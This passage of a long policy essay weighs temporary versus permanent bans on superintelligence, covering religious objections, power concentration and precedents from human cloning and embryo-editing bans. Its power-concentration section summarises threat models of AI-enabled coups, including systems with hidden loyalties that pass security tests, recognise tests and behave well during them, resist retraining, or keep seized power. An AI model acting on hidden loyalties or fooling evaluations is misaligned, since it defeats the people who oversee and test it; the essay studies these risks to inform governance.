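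Evidence that researchers could control a superintelligence would not change his mind, because he objects to the desire to control everything. A referendum would not change it either, because he would take majority support for the machine as a sign of how far the unmaking had gone. Of the religious writers and leaders discussed here, he most clearly rejects superintelligence even if it were safe and the public wanted it.

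Kingsnorth is nonetheless an uncomfortable ally for people who want a law. His remedy is a kind of asceticism, in which people and communities refuse technologies for spiritual reasons. Some would limit which technologies they use, and others would give up screens altogether. This keeps a household free of AI but doesn't stop a company in California from building a superintelligence. That takes treaties, inspectors and satellite images, which are the work of the states that Kingsnorth counts as part of the Machine.

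Kingsnorth's argument also covers far more than superintelligence. He objects to much of the internet and would object to tool AI too. A Catholic hospital's use of AI to read scans is compatible with *Antiqua et Nova* but not with his argument.

Someone who doesn't share his faith has little reason to accept the claim about demons, and no experiment could test it. His description of people slowly losing the habit of doing things for themselves doesn't depend on that claim. Without it, however, the argument is a humanist one, and its defenders have to answer the same questions about how many people would be harmed and how badly.

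### Invention as a gift from God

Believers on the other side say that God gave people reason so that they would use it. *Antiqua et Nova* also makes this argument. It calls scientific achievements gifts from God and ends by describing technological progress as "part of God's plan for creation". It adds that not all technical advances are real progress, so the argument doesn't permit building just anything, but it does put the burden on objectors to say what is wrong with a particular machine.

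In 1950, in the paper that proposed his test for machine intelligence, Alan Turing answered the charge that making a thinking machine would usurp God's power. He argued that parents don't steal God's power to create souls when they have a child, and that engineers would likewise only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing was not religious and didn't take the objection very seriously, but his reply is good, because a believer who thinks God can give a soul to an embryo in a laboratory dish needs some reason why he could not give one to a computer. The Vatican's reason is that human intelligence belongs to a living body. Turing's comparison also doesn't address the concern that a machine could threaten the human species, which a child usually doesn't.

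The Mormon Transhumanist Association, an independent group founded in 2006, sees using technology to overcome human limits as not just permitted but something like a duty. Mormons traditionally believe that people can become like God, so they see the ambition that other Christians condemn in the story of Babel as close to the purpose of life. The association's members affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" to achieve that purpose, and they expect them to help bring about immortality and even resurrection.

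Few other Christians accept this. The Vatican criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle rather than as part of what a person is. The association is small and does not speak for the Mormon church, but its existence shows that a person can take scripture seriously and look forward to superhuman intelligence. This doesn't mean anyone should build it soon, and a member who believed a careless attempt would kill everybody could support a long ban for the same religious reasons.

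### Religious reasons in secular law

A statute binds atheists as well as believers, so the reasons behind it matter. American courts don't strike down a law merely because it agrees with a religion. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld state laws that closed shops on Sundays, because a shared day of rest now had a secular purpose. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), it struck down a Louisiana law on teaching "creation science" because the legislators' main purpose was religious. The Court has since put more weight on history than on purpose, which makes the boundary harder to predict. A ban on superintelligence would still be safe if legislators passed it to prevent extinction, but it would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if its only stated purpose was to prevent idolatry.

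Political philosophers ask instead what citizens owe one another when they make laws. John Rawls thought people may argue from their religion in public as long as they also offer, in due course, reasons that others could accept. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, replied that this is unfair to believers whose views on justice rest entirely on their religion. Jürgen Habermas, who was not religious, wanted believers to speak freely but expected legislators to translate what they said into common terms. His example was the belief that humans are made in God's image, which secular people have translated into the equal dignity of everyone.

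Some of the religious arguments against superintelligence translate well into secular terms. Stewardship becomes the claim that people should keep governing themselves. The teaching on embodied reason becomes a rule that a human must answer for every serious decision, and Babel can become a warning about concentrated power. The argument from idolatry loses most of its content, because a secular state has no view on what deserves worship. Kingsnorth's claims about demons and Jeremiah's fear that people will forget God don't translate at all.

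The parts of the religious case that survive mostly require human control, which a future superintelligence might satisfy. Most of the parts that would forbid even a safe and popular superintelligence are lost. Human dignity may be an exception, since legislators of many beliefs have cited it to support permanent bans on human cloning. But that precedent may not extend to AI, because cloning creates a human being and the Vatican insists that AI is not one.

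Believers can vote on religious grounds without restating them in secular terms. Under the 2025 Statement's condition of public buy-in, a citizen who withholds her support because she thinks superintelligence is an idol counts as much as one who has read the safety research. The ban would last for as long as enough people agreed with her. But she would have to persuade them, and if most people came to want superintelligence, her religious objection, which they had never shared, would be the only one of her reasons that still applied.

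## Power concentration as a reason to refuse even aligned superintelligence

Almost nobody, whatever their religion or idea of a good life, wants a ruler they can't remove. The argument from power builds on this, so it can persuade many people who reject the humanist and religious objections to superintelligence. Its defenders assume for the sake of argument that engineers have solved alignment and that the machine does exactly what its controller wants. They worry about what the controller could then do to everyone else.

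Rulers have always needed other people. A dictator can't arrest a million opponents himself, so he depends on police officers to make the arrests, clerks to keep the files and workers to pay for it all, and sometimes these people refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A superintelligence with enough robots could do the work of the police, clerks and workers, and an aligned one would not refuse.

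Solving alignment would make the danger of concentrated power worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that has its own goals. Research that makes AI obedient and predictable removes that obstacle. Some safety features would even help him. If an AI is corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals, then whoever gains control of it can also give it new ones. They write that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

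The danger is smaller if the AI serves everyone whose interests matter morally, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment of this kind need not lead to misuse. But the alignment might not last. A small amount of further training can make today's models stop refusing harmful requests, and someone could use the same techniques to make a superintelligence that served humanity serve him instead. A superintelligence determined to resist such retraining would probably succeed, but then nobody could correct it either, and it would not meet the 2025 Statement's requirement that it be controllable.

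The argument matters only if people can control a superintelligence. One reader of *The perpetual technological cage* objected that such a machine would not take orders from humans by default. The writer agreed that losing control was the primary risk, but saw "a global, perpetual monopoly on power" as a second one that would remain even if the companies kept control. Someone convinced by Stop AI's case against control doesn't need the argument from power, which is aimed at people who expect engineers to keep a superintelligence under control.

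### How a few people could seize a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. The AI would need to match or beat the best human experts only in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a few leaders. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to follow his orders, and defend each replacement as a way to save money or lives. Armies teach soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, but an AI system would refuse them only if somebody had trained it to. After enough replacements, the president could ignore a court or an election result without needing any human's cooperation.

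The head of an AI company could also build systems that are secretly loyal to him. They would pass every security test and serve the army well until he ordered them to act for him. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, one such system could pass its loyalty on to later ones, including those built after he left the company. Testing might not reveal the loyalty, because a capable system could recognise a test and behave well during it.

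The remaining danger is exclusive access: a few people at a company or in a government might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while their rivals had nothing comparable. This becomes more likely if AI improves quickly, because a six-month lead, which means little in most industries, could be decisive during recursive self-improvement.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against AI-assisted coups. Developers would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, let auditors search them for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures, none of which is a permanent ban, assume that people will build very capable AI and can make it reasonably safe for democracy.

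Comments on *AI-enabled coups* raise the point that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment works, since the AIs would have handed power to the person who asked for it. But anyone who attempted one would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use humans to watch them, so a misaligned system could very easily keep the power for itself. People who fear only loss of control therefore also have a reason to worry about human coups.

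### How people could lose power without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers to function. A government that depends on taxes needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn money, and one that wants a motivated army has to give soldiers a reason to fight. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

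AI could remove people's influence over companies and the state one reasonable decision at a time. Competing companies would hand decisions to their AIs, as Aguirre also expects. Wages now make up about 60% of the American economy, according to the paper. If AI did most of the work, that share would fall, and households would have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce. The government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money instead of funding it. They might still vote, but they could no longer threaten to stop work, and an automated police force could stop a revolt before it began.

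Even if every AI were aligned with the company that owns it, competition could still push all the companies away from what people want.

The best evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with income that doesn't come from taxes tend to be less answerable to the people they govern. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they come first. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay a good deal of tax, and no country has yet been rich without needing its people at all.

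*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An effective ban would interrupt that progress, and public anger over lost jobs might too.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require superintelligence. General AI that could replace most workers would be enough, including some systems that Aguirre would keep as tools. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence mainly to keep people economically necessary would therefore have to ban those systems too, and would lose many of the allies who want to keep tool AI.

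Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan, and they expect limits on AI to be "mostly" stopgaps, because countries that gave up its benefits would fall behind. Even so, they think people can still deal with the danger and enjoy much of what AI offers, so they don't conclude that people should give it up for good.

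### The race and the Pentagon

Two disputes in 2026 showed how governments behave when they expect AI to bring power. On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). A day later, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) reported him as saying that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

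Trump had also announced that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence", so he may not have been talking about machines that outperform all humans. A politician's belief that the winner would dominate matters for what he is likely to do, even though it does not show that the belief is true. A leader who expects the winner to dominate has a strong reason to win and little reason to share, and other countries' leaders can draw the same conclusion.

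The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was closer to a soldier refusing an order. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

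Both sides had a point. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves could in principle build in a hidden loyalty. But if it gives up that ability, it can no longer refuse to take part in surveillance it thinks is wrong, and an obedient AI won't refuse either. The more the government protects itself against a disloyal supplier, the fewer people can stop it from abusing its own power. The case concerns two specific uses of present-day AI, and the courts could still disagree with the government and with each other. A government with an obedient superintelligence might be able to ignore court rulings.

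### The premise that leads to "never"

All this shows that an aligned superintelligence would be dangerous under today's institutions. The case for a permanent ban also requires the premise that people can't trust any institution, including ones they haven't yet invented, to hold such power indefinitely.

The word "indefinitely" is important because even an excellent institution's founders will die, and their successors may be corrupt or merely careless. If a ruler with an obedient superintelligence could never be overthrown, a single failure would be permanent. Any constant yearly chance of failure would then make disaster almost certain eventually, by the same arithmetic that Stop AI's organiser relies on.

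History supports the premise somewhat, but less than it may seem to. Many republics have turned into dictatorships, but many dictatorships have also fallen, and some democracies have survived leaders who wanted to end them, often because officials and soldiers refused to cooperate. A superintelligence would remove that protection, so the past success of democratic institutions is a poor guide to how they would handle one. This is a reason for pessimism about institutions that depend on people refusing to cooperate, but it doesn't show that nobody could design one that worked differently.

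Hardly anyone seems to support a permanent ban for this reason alone. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI comes close, but her group's main case for a permanent ban is about safety. Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban and often warns about oligarchs, though he gives other reasons too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with an aligned system, yet they recommend better governance and technical safeguards. One likely explanation is that people who think hard about abuses of power usually want to design ways to prevent them, and anyone who believes those would work no longer has this reason for a permanent ban.

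For someone who does accept it, a referendum in favour of superintelligence would not settle the question, because even voters who approve of the people who will control the machine next year can't know who will control it in a century. She is therefore a true "never", though unlike the schoolteacher, she might not object to the machine itself.

### Could many owners keep one another in check?

Spreading control among many groups, the obvious alternative to a single all-powerful controller, has its own risks. According to the blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), restricting AI to a few trusted groups makes some disasters less likely but concentrates power, while distributing it widely reduces that concentration but makes those disasters more likely. The writer expects neither extreme to end well.

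A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose ten organisations each control a superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of one day trying to seize power, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

If any single attempt would succeed, ten controllers are eight times as dangerous as one. But if a takeover needed at least six of the ten to take part, the chance would be about 3 in a million. These figures rest on invented probabilities, but they show that distributing superintelligence reduces the risk if the other owners can stop an attack and greatly increases it if they can't.

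Nobody knows whether superintelligence would favour attack or defence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, warns that even where defence eventually has the advantage, attackers may be ahead at first. With superintelligence, the first successful attack might leave defenders no chance to catch up. The ten organisations might not be independent either. If they all bought their systems from one developer who had built in a hidden loyalty, all ten would follow that developer's orders. This is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to use several suppliers.

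Even if the owners kept one another in check, they would still compete, and competition drives gradual disempowerment. Spreading power is a reasonable defence against a coup, but on its own it could speed up this gradual loss of human control.

### Building the institutions first

Most people who worry about concentrated power would rather delay superintelligence until better institutions exist. The halt in MIRI's draft treaty is partly meant to allow time to build them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified US-China slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The extra time is also meant to help governments deal with unemployment and concentrated power.

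David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, would go further. In an interview Mattila published in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he says that governments should get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the means of making more. People would then use the time to work out the technical and social questions "to our satisfaction". His measures are as drastic as those of most people who say "never", but he expects the questions to have answers.

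Krueger also doubts that a small group of humans would stay in power for long. The people who gained most from AI would be those who let it make the most decisions, and eventually the AI would decide how to spend its owner's money. If he is right, institutions would have to stop people from giving their power to AI as well as prevent human dictatorship.

An advocate of a permanent ban can reply that nobody could test such an institution in advance, since it might behave perfectly for fifty years because it had no superintelligence to abuse. So Ball's objection about testing a superintelligence also applies to its controllers.

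How governments use weaker AI systems could offer some evidence about whether they can be trusted with superintelligence. It would support the "not yet" side if they accepted binding limits on surveillance, let outsiders audit their military AI, and gave up useful powers when courts told them to. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's conditions is evidence against that side, but it is one dispute involving one government. Such cases could not show that no possible institution could ever deserve trust.

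### A ban needs enforcers

A permanent worldwide ban would also require powerful institutions. Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, objects that Krueger's proposals would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Well-connected companies might benefit, and everyone else might lose freedoms that are hard to recover.

Krueger shares part of this worry. When Mattila asked whether governments could require a human to make the important decisions, Krueger answered that enforcing this would take unprecedented surveillance, because AI is software that people can run on their own computers. He called that approach "lock it down" and thought it dangerous because it would concentrate power. He prefers to remove the chips because a few companies make them and governments would not have to watch what people did at home.

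The draft treaty answers that the present course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk", since whoever developed an aligned superintelligence might gain more power than any treaty agency. This argument is convincing for the next few years. An agency that inspects chip factories depends on human inspectors, who can refuse orders, and on governments, some of which voters can remove. A country's leaders could abuse the agency, but they couldn't use it to replace their army.

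This argument is less convincing for a permanent ban. If a home computer were eventually enough to train a superintelligence, as PauseAI fears, governments would have to either give up the ban or monitor ordinary computers everywhere, which is what Krueger wanted to avoid. They would probably face that choice under a permanent ban, while a five-year or even a thirty-year ban might end first.

People who want a permanent ban because they think no institution deserves lasting trust would still have to trust one to enforce it. They can reply that the public could still overthrow an agency with cameras and inspectors, but not a ruler with a superintelligence. That is a good answer as long as the agency has no superintelligence. But its staff would know more than anyone else about how to build one, and would be in charge of checking that nobody had.

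## Human cloning bans: a permanent prohibition based on dignity

Lawmakers faced the same choice between "not yet" and "never" over human cloning. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They had replaced an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, with one from the adult cell, and another ewe had carried the embryo to birth. The same method might work in people, and within a year governments were drafting bans on human cloning.

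People could use a cloned human embryo in two ways. In reproductive cloning, a doctor puts the embryo in a womb, and the baby has the same nuclear genes as a living or dead person. In research cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys it, in the hope of learning to treat diseases. Almost nobody wanted cloned babies, but people disagreed bitterly about the research, and several attempts to ban reproductive cloning failed as a result.

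### Two American commissions

In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Bill Clinton, concluded that "at this time" it was morally unacceptable to try to create a child by cloning. The members agreed on this because the technique was unsafe. They had also heard concerns that a cloned child might feel less of an individual and that cloning might tempt people to treat others as objects. They thought the country needed more time to discuss these concerns, some of which were speculative. Whether the country would eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently was "an open question".

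They therefore asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years unless legislators renewed it. Clinton's draft bill, now in the papers of his Domestic Policy Council, gave the commission four and a half years to report on whether the ban should continue. ETC Group, a campaign organisation then called RAFI, replied that "A five year ban is no ban at all." It expected the biotech industry to wait for the outcry to fade and then start selling. Matthew Barnett has the opposite fear about AI, that a temporary ban will go on forever. Congress never passed the bill, so neither prediction was tested.

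The next president, George W. Bush, appointed his own panel, the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. It published *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* in 2002. One of the 18 members missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*. The table shows what the other 17 thought of each practice, taken separately.

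| Practice | Permit now, with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning to produce children | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Cloning for research | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The council called cloning to produce children "not only unsafe but morally unacceptable", Baptist Press reported, so a safer technique would not have satisfied it. The members considered a "mere moratorium" but rejected it because they feared losing the "best chance to get a permanent ban on this practice before it occurs". The same argument applies to many technologies, which are easiest to ban while nobody profits from them, although that is also when legislators know least about what they are giving up. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason thought a moratorium would have been the morally appropriate choice.

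Kass had given his reasons for "never" in an essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997). People are repelled by cloning, he wrote, because they feel "immediately and without argument" that it violates things they rightly hold dear (quoted in Arsanjani 2006, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*). He also offered arguments, for instance that cloning turns having a child into manufacturing one, but he thought the feeling was itself evidence. Such feelings change, however. In vitro fertilisation disturbed many people in the 1970s, when Kass himself argued against it, and millions of families have used it since. Kass admitted that people calmly accept things that once repelled them, though he doubted that this was always an improvement. Repugnance is decent evidence of what the public will tolerate now, but it gives weak support to a permanent ban.

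On cloning for research, the seven members who wanted a ban joined the three who wanted to wait, and they recommended a four-year moratorium by ten votes to seven. Most opponents of the research thought it always wrong to make an embryo in order to destroy it. But the moratorium they supported would have lapsed after four years if Congress did nothing, allowing the research to begin. In return, they would get four years without the research and a chance to persuade the public. People who say "never" concede much less by supporting the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, since the ban it describes stays in force if nobody acts.

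The minority wrote that uncertainty about the value of the research "can only be overcome by doing the research", an objection Dean Ball would later make about superintelligence. In a personal statement published with the report, one member of the President's Council on Bioethics called it "logically flawed" to impose a moratorium to wait for better information. The majority answered that scientists could learn much from cloned animals in the meantime, and might find methods that raised no moral problem.

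Congress enacted neither proposal, but scientists did find such a method. In 2006 and 2007, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues showed how to turn ordinary cells, first from mice and then from people, into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without making an embryo. Much of the demand for research cloning then disappeared. Had Congress passed a four-year moratorium in 2002, it would have expired more than a year before the human cells arrived. People who want to keep tool AI hope that narrow systems will similarly find the cures and leave little reason to want a superintelligence.

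### What "dignity" forbids

Outside the United States, officials had already banned reproductive cloning in the name of human dignity. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 11 forbids practices that are "contrary to human dignity" and gives the reproductive cloning of people as an example. The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *UNESCO Declarations on Bioethics and Human Rights*, but the declaration is not binding.

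The first binding ban followed in January 1998 with the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which adds to the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights. Article 1 prohibits any "intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", including one who has died. Laurance reported in The Independent that nineteen countries signed it at once, but Britain did not. Governments may not make exceptions to the ban, such as for public health, that the convention allows elsewhere. But any of them can leave the protocol by giving three to four months' notice. Langlois (2017) notes in *The global governance of human cloning* that only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017.

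The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) argues that deliberate cloning violates dignity because it instrumentalises the child, treating her as a tool for other people's purposes. It also objects that cloning fixes her genes in advance, whereas ordinary reproduction leaves them to chance, which the report says probably makes people freer. The report is clearer than most official texts that the ban should be permanent, since it says cloning would still not be justified in a future case where nobody was using the clone for anything.

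But if cloning is wrong because it instrumentalises the child, it is hard to see why it would still be wrong in cases where it doesn't. The drafters would then have to rely on their point about chance. Article 2 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* raises another difficulty, because it says that dignity makes it imperative "not to reduce individuals to their genetic characteristics". Someone who thinks a clone could have no identity of her own because she shares her genes with another person is reducing her in this way. Identical twins also share their genes, and nobody thinks they have less dignity.

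The best-known criticism comes from the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin. In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), an editorial in the BMJ, she argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics either mean respect for persons and their autonomy, in which case people should say so, or are slogans. One of her examples was the Bush council's report, which has dignity in its title but, she complained, contains no analysis of it. She argued that without criteria, nobody can tell when a person's dignity has suffered. If she is right, a ban based on dignity depends on some other reason, such as harm to the child, and should end if that reason stops applying, so a ban meant to be permanent might turn out to be temporary.

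Defenders can reply that dignity can't be just another name for autonomy, because the two sometimes conflict. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-tossing, in which nightclub customers threw a man with dwarfism for fun. The judges decided that it violated human dignity regardless of whether the man, Manuel Wackenheim, consented. He wanted to keep his job, and protested that for him dignity meant having work. The case shows that dignity is a distinct concept, but not that courts ought to use it.

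Jürgen Habermas makes a reply that suits cloning better. He argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that people can regard one another as equals partly because nobody designed anybody else. A clone would know that another person had chosen her genes, and might be unable to see herself as the undivided author of her own life, as Lin (2026) puts it in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*. Autonomy in Macklin's sense doesn't easily cover this, because no child exists to consent or refuse when the choice is made. However, the reply depends on how clones would feel, and some might not mind.

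The vagueness that Macklin complains about is also useful. In 1948 Brazil wanted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to say that God made people in his own image. The drafters preferred words such as "dignity", which Eleanor Roosevelt later said "left it to each of us to put in our own reason". A permanent ban based on dignity can attract a wide coalition in the same way, as long as nobody has to define exactly what the word covers.

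### How Britain defined the crime

UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* does not mention dignity. It sets a maximum penalty of ten years in prison for placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". In the parliamentary debate (UK Parliament, 2001), the health minister Lord Hunt called human cloning "both an unsafe and an unethical procedure". A legislator could vote for the Act out of concern for safety alone or because they would never accept cloning.

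Parliament acted in a hurry because a court had found a gap in its earlier law. The 1990 law covered embryos "where fertilisation is complete", and the method used to clone Dolly the sheep involves no fertilisation. On 15 November 2001, in a case brought by the ProLife Alliance, a High Court judge took those words literally and ruled that the law did not apply to cloned embryos. Until the new Act became law 19 days later, anyone could legally have tried to clone a person in Britain.

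This time ministers avoided naming a cloning technique. Hazel Blears told the Commons that the UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill* permitted fertilisation and banned everything else so that it would cover methods still thought impossible. Langlois says most countries' laws instead name the method used to create Dolly the sheep, and so miss newer ones. A law against superintelligence could fail in the same way if it banned only training runs above a certain size and somebody reached the same ability by other means. Critics pointed out that even the British wording did not cover putting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb.

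The Act had no expiry date, but Parliament replaced it in 2008 when it rewrote the law on embryos. The new law still bans cloning babies. It also lets ministers permit a procedure that prevents a mother from passing on serious mitochondrial disease, and they did so in 2015. Britain's permanent ban has outlasted the Act because legislators kept supporting it, and its wording would not have stopped them from ending it.

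### The treaty nearly every country wanted

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. They wanted to leave research cloning until later, although both countries had already banned it at home. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they expected a treaty covering both kinds of cloning to fail. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws from the time, says that all countries agreed on banning cloned babies. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider the proposal.

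The United States, Spain and the Vatican, a non-voting observer at the UN, insisted that the same treaty ban research cloning. They objected to the narrow ban because it would let scientists create cloned embryos but forbid anyone to let them be born. The campaign group C-Fam argues in *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* that this would in effect require the embryos to die. Britain, China, Singapore and others would not give up research that might lead to treatments. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries supported the total ban, enough to prevent a consensus.

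Positions then hardened. Belgium and its allies began to ask for a treaty that explicitly approved of research cloning, which the original plan had not mentioned. The German parliament told its government to stop promoting a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning, which was punishable by prison in Germany. On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, proposed postponing the matter for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Supporters of the total ban believed they had the votes to begin negotiations, so a single vote may have stopped them. The Assembly later shortened the delay to a year, but by then hardly anyone expected a treaty.

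The European protocol leaves each country to decide what "human being" means, so governments that disagreed about embryos could still sign it. Some delegates suggested the same compromise at the UN, but supporters of the total ban refused, Arsanjani reports. The Vatican told the other delegations, "The world cannot take two different roads."

The countries settled for a non-binding declaration that calls on them to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" these are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the declaration condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", in which case each country can decide how much to condemn. The French and Spanish versions lean towards the second meaning.

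The phrase "not lifted before" in the 2025 Statement satisfies both sides because it can be read two ways. Ambiguous wording did not achieve this in the UN declaration on human cloning, because several governments expected others to hold them to the stricter reading. The British delegate said he could not in good faith vote for wording that could be interpreted as a call for a total ban, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Legislators who vote for a bill run the same risk, unlike celebrities who sign an open letter.

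Every government opposed cloning babies, and in February 2005 Belgium made a last attempt to preserve that agreement. Its amendment called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright, and other kinds of cloning only so far as they violated human dignity. The committee rejected it by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, because the wording implied that some cloning for research could be acceptable. Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared.

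On 8 March the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so 44% of the members voted for it. (The Center for Genetics and Society counts 87 in favour, but the UN's list of votes has 84.) Canada and Norway voted against it, although they banned all human cloning at home.

UNESCO tried again in 2008. Its expert committee recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, dropped the idea in 2009, revived it in 2010 and gave up in 2011. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, records that when Germany and Brazil called a treaty premature, one expert asked why they had thought it timely in 2001. The committee's chair concluded that governments would never agree because their underlying disagreement was about the status of the embryo, a philosophical question. Langlois puts more of the blame on short, formal meetings and a consensus rule that gave every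 member a veto. The experts called for a binding ban again in 2015, but UNESCO had not begun to draft one by 2017.

The campaign against superintelligence could fail in the same way. The cloning coalition divided over how much to ban, not over how long the ban should last, which the delegates who explained their votes in 2005 hardly mentioned. Those who wanted a broader ban saw the narrow one as approval of everything it left out. Opponents of superintelligence also disagree about how much to ban. Stop AI would ban far more than Aguirre would, and might see a treaty that banned only superintelligence much as the Vatican saw the narrow cloning ban. The French and German approach of first banning what everyone opposes is still sensible, but the text should say that it takes no position on the rest, as the Council of Europe's explanatory report does for research cloning.

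### Edited embryos: a moratorium instead

Scientists and officials have mostly treated heritable genome editing, which changes the genes of an embryo and its descendants, as a case for "not yet". UNESCO distinguished it from cloning as early as 1997. Its declaration bans reproductive cloning but only asks experts to study heritable changes, which UNESCO said "could be" contrary to dignity. Europe's Oviedo Convention is stricter, because Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants and sets no time limit (Center for Genetics and Society, *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*).

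In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues published *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (2019) in Nature. They asked governments to prohibit further such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and stressed that they did not want a permanent ban. Under their proposal, a country could afterwards permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, weighed the case openly and found broad agreement among its own people. These conditions resemble those in the 2025 Statement, except that each country could decide for itself.

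The five years ended in 2024. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their leaders think understanding the risks will take longer than that, so they presumably expect the moratorium to be renewed.

Temporary bans can last a long time if people keep renewing them. In December 2015 the US Congress stopped regulators from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept doing so. It has now lasted longer than Britain's Act of 2001, which was supposed to be permanent.

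The texts differ in what would happen if legislators did nothing, which may matter more in practice than whether anyone calls a ban permanent.

| Proposal or law | What it forbids | Main reason | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997 | Cloned babies | Safety | The ban expires after three to five years |
| Council of Europe, 1998 | Cloned babies | Dignity | The ban continues |
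| President's Council on Bioethics, 2002 | Cloned babies | Morality and safety | The ban continues |
| President's Council majority, 2002 | Research cloning | Unsettled moral and scientific questions | The moratorium lapses after four years |
| Lander and colleagues, 2019 | Edited babies | Safety and lack of public agreement | The moratorium ends after about five years, and each country decides |
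| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Several | The ban continues |

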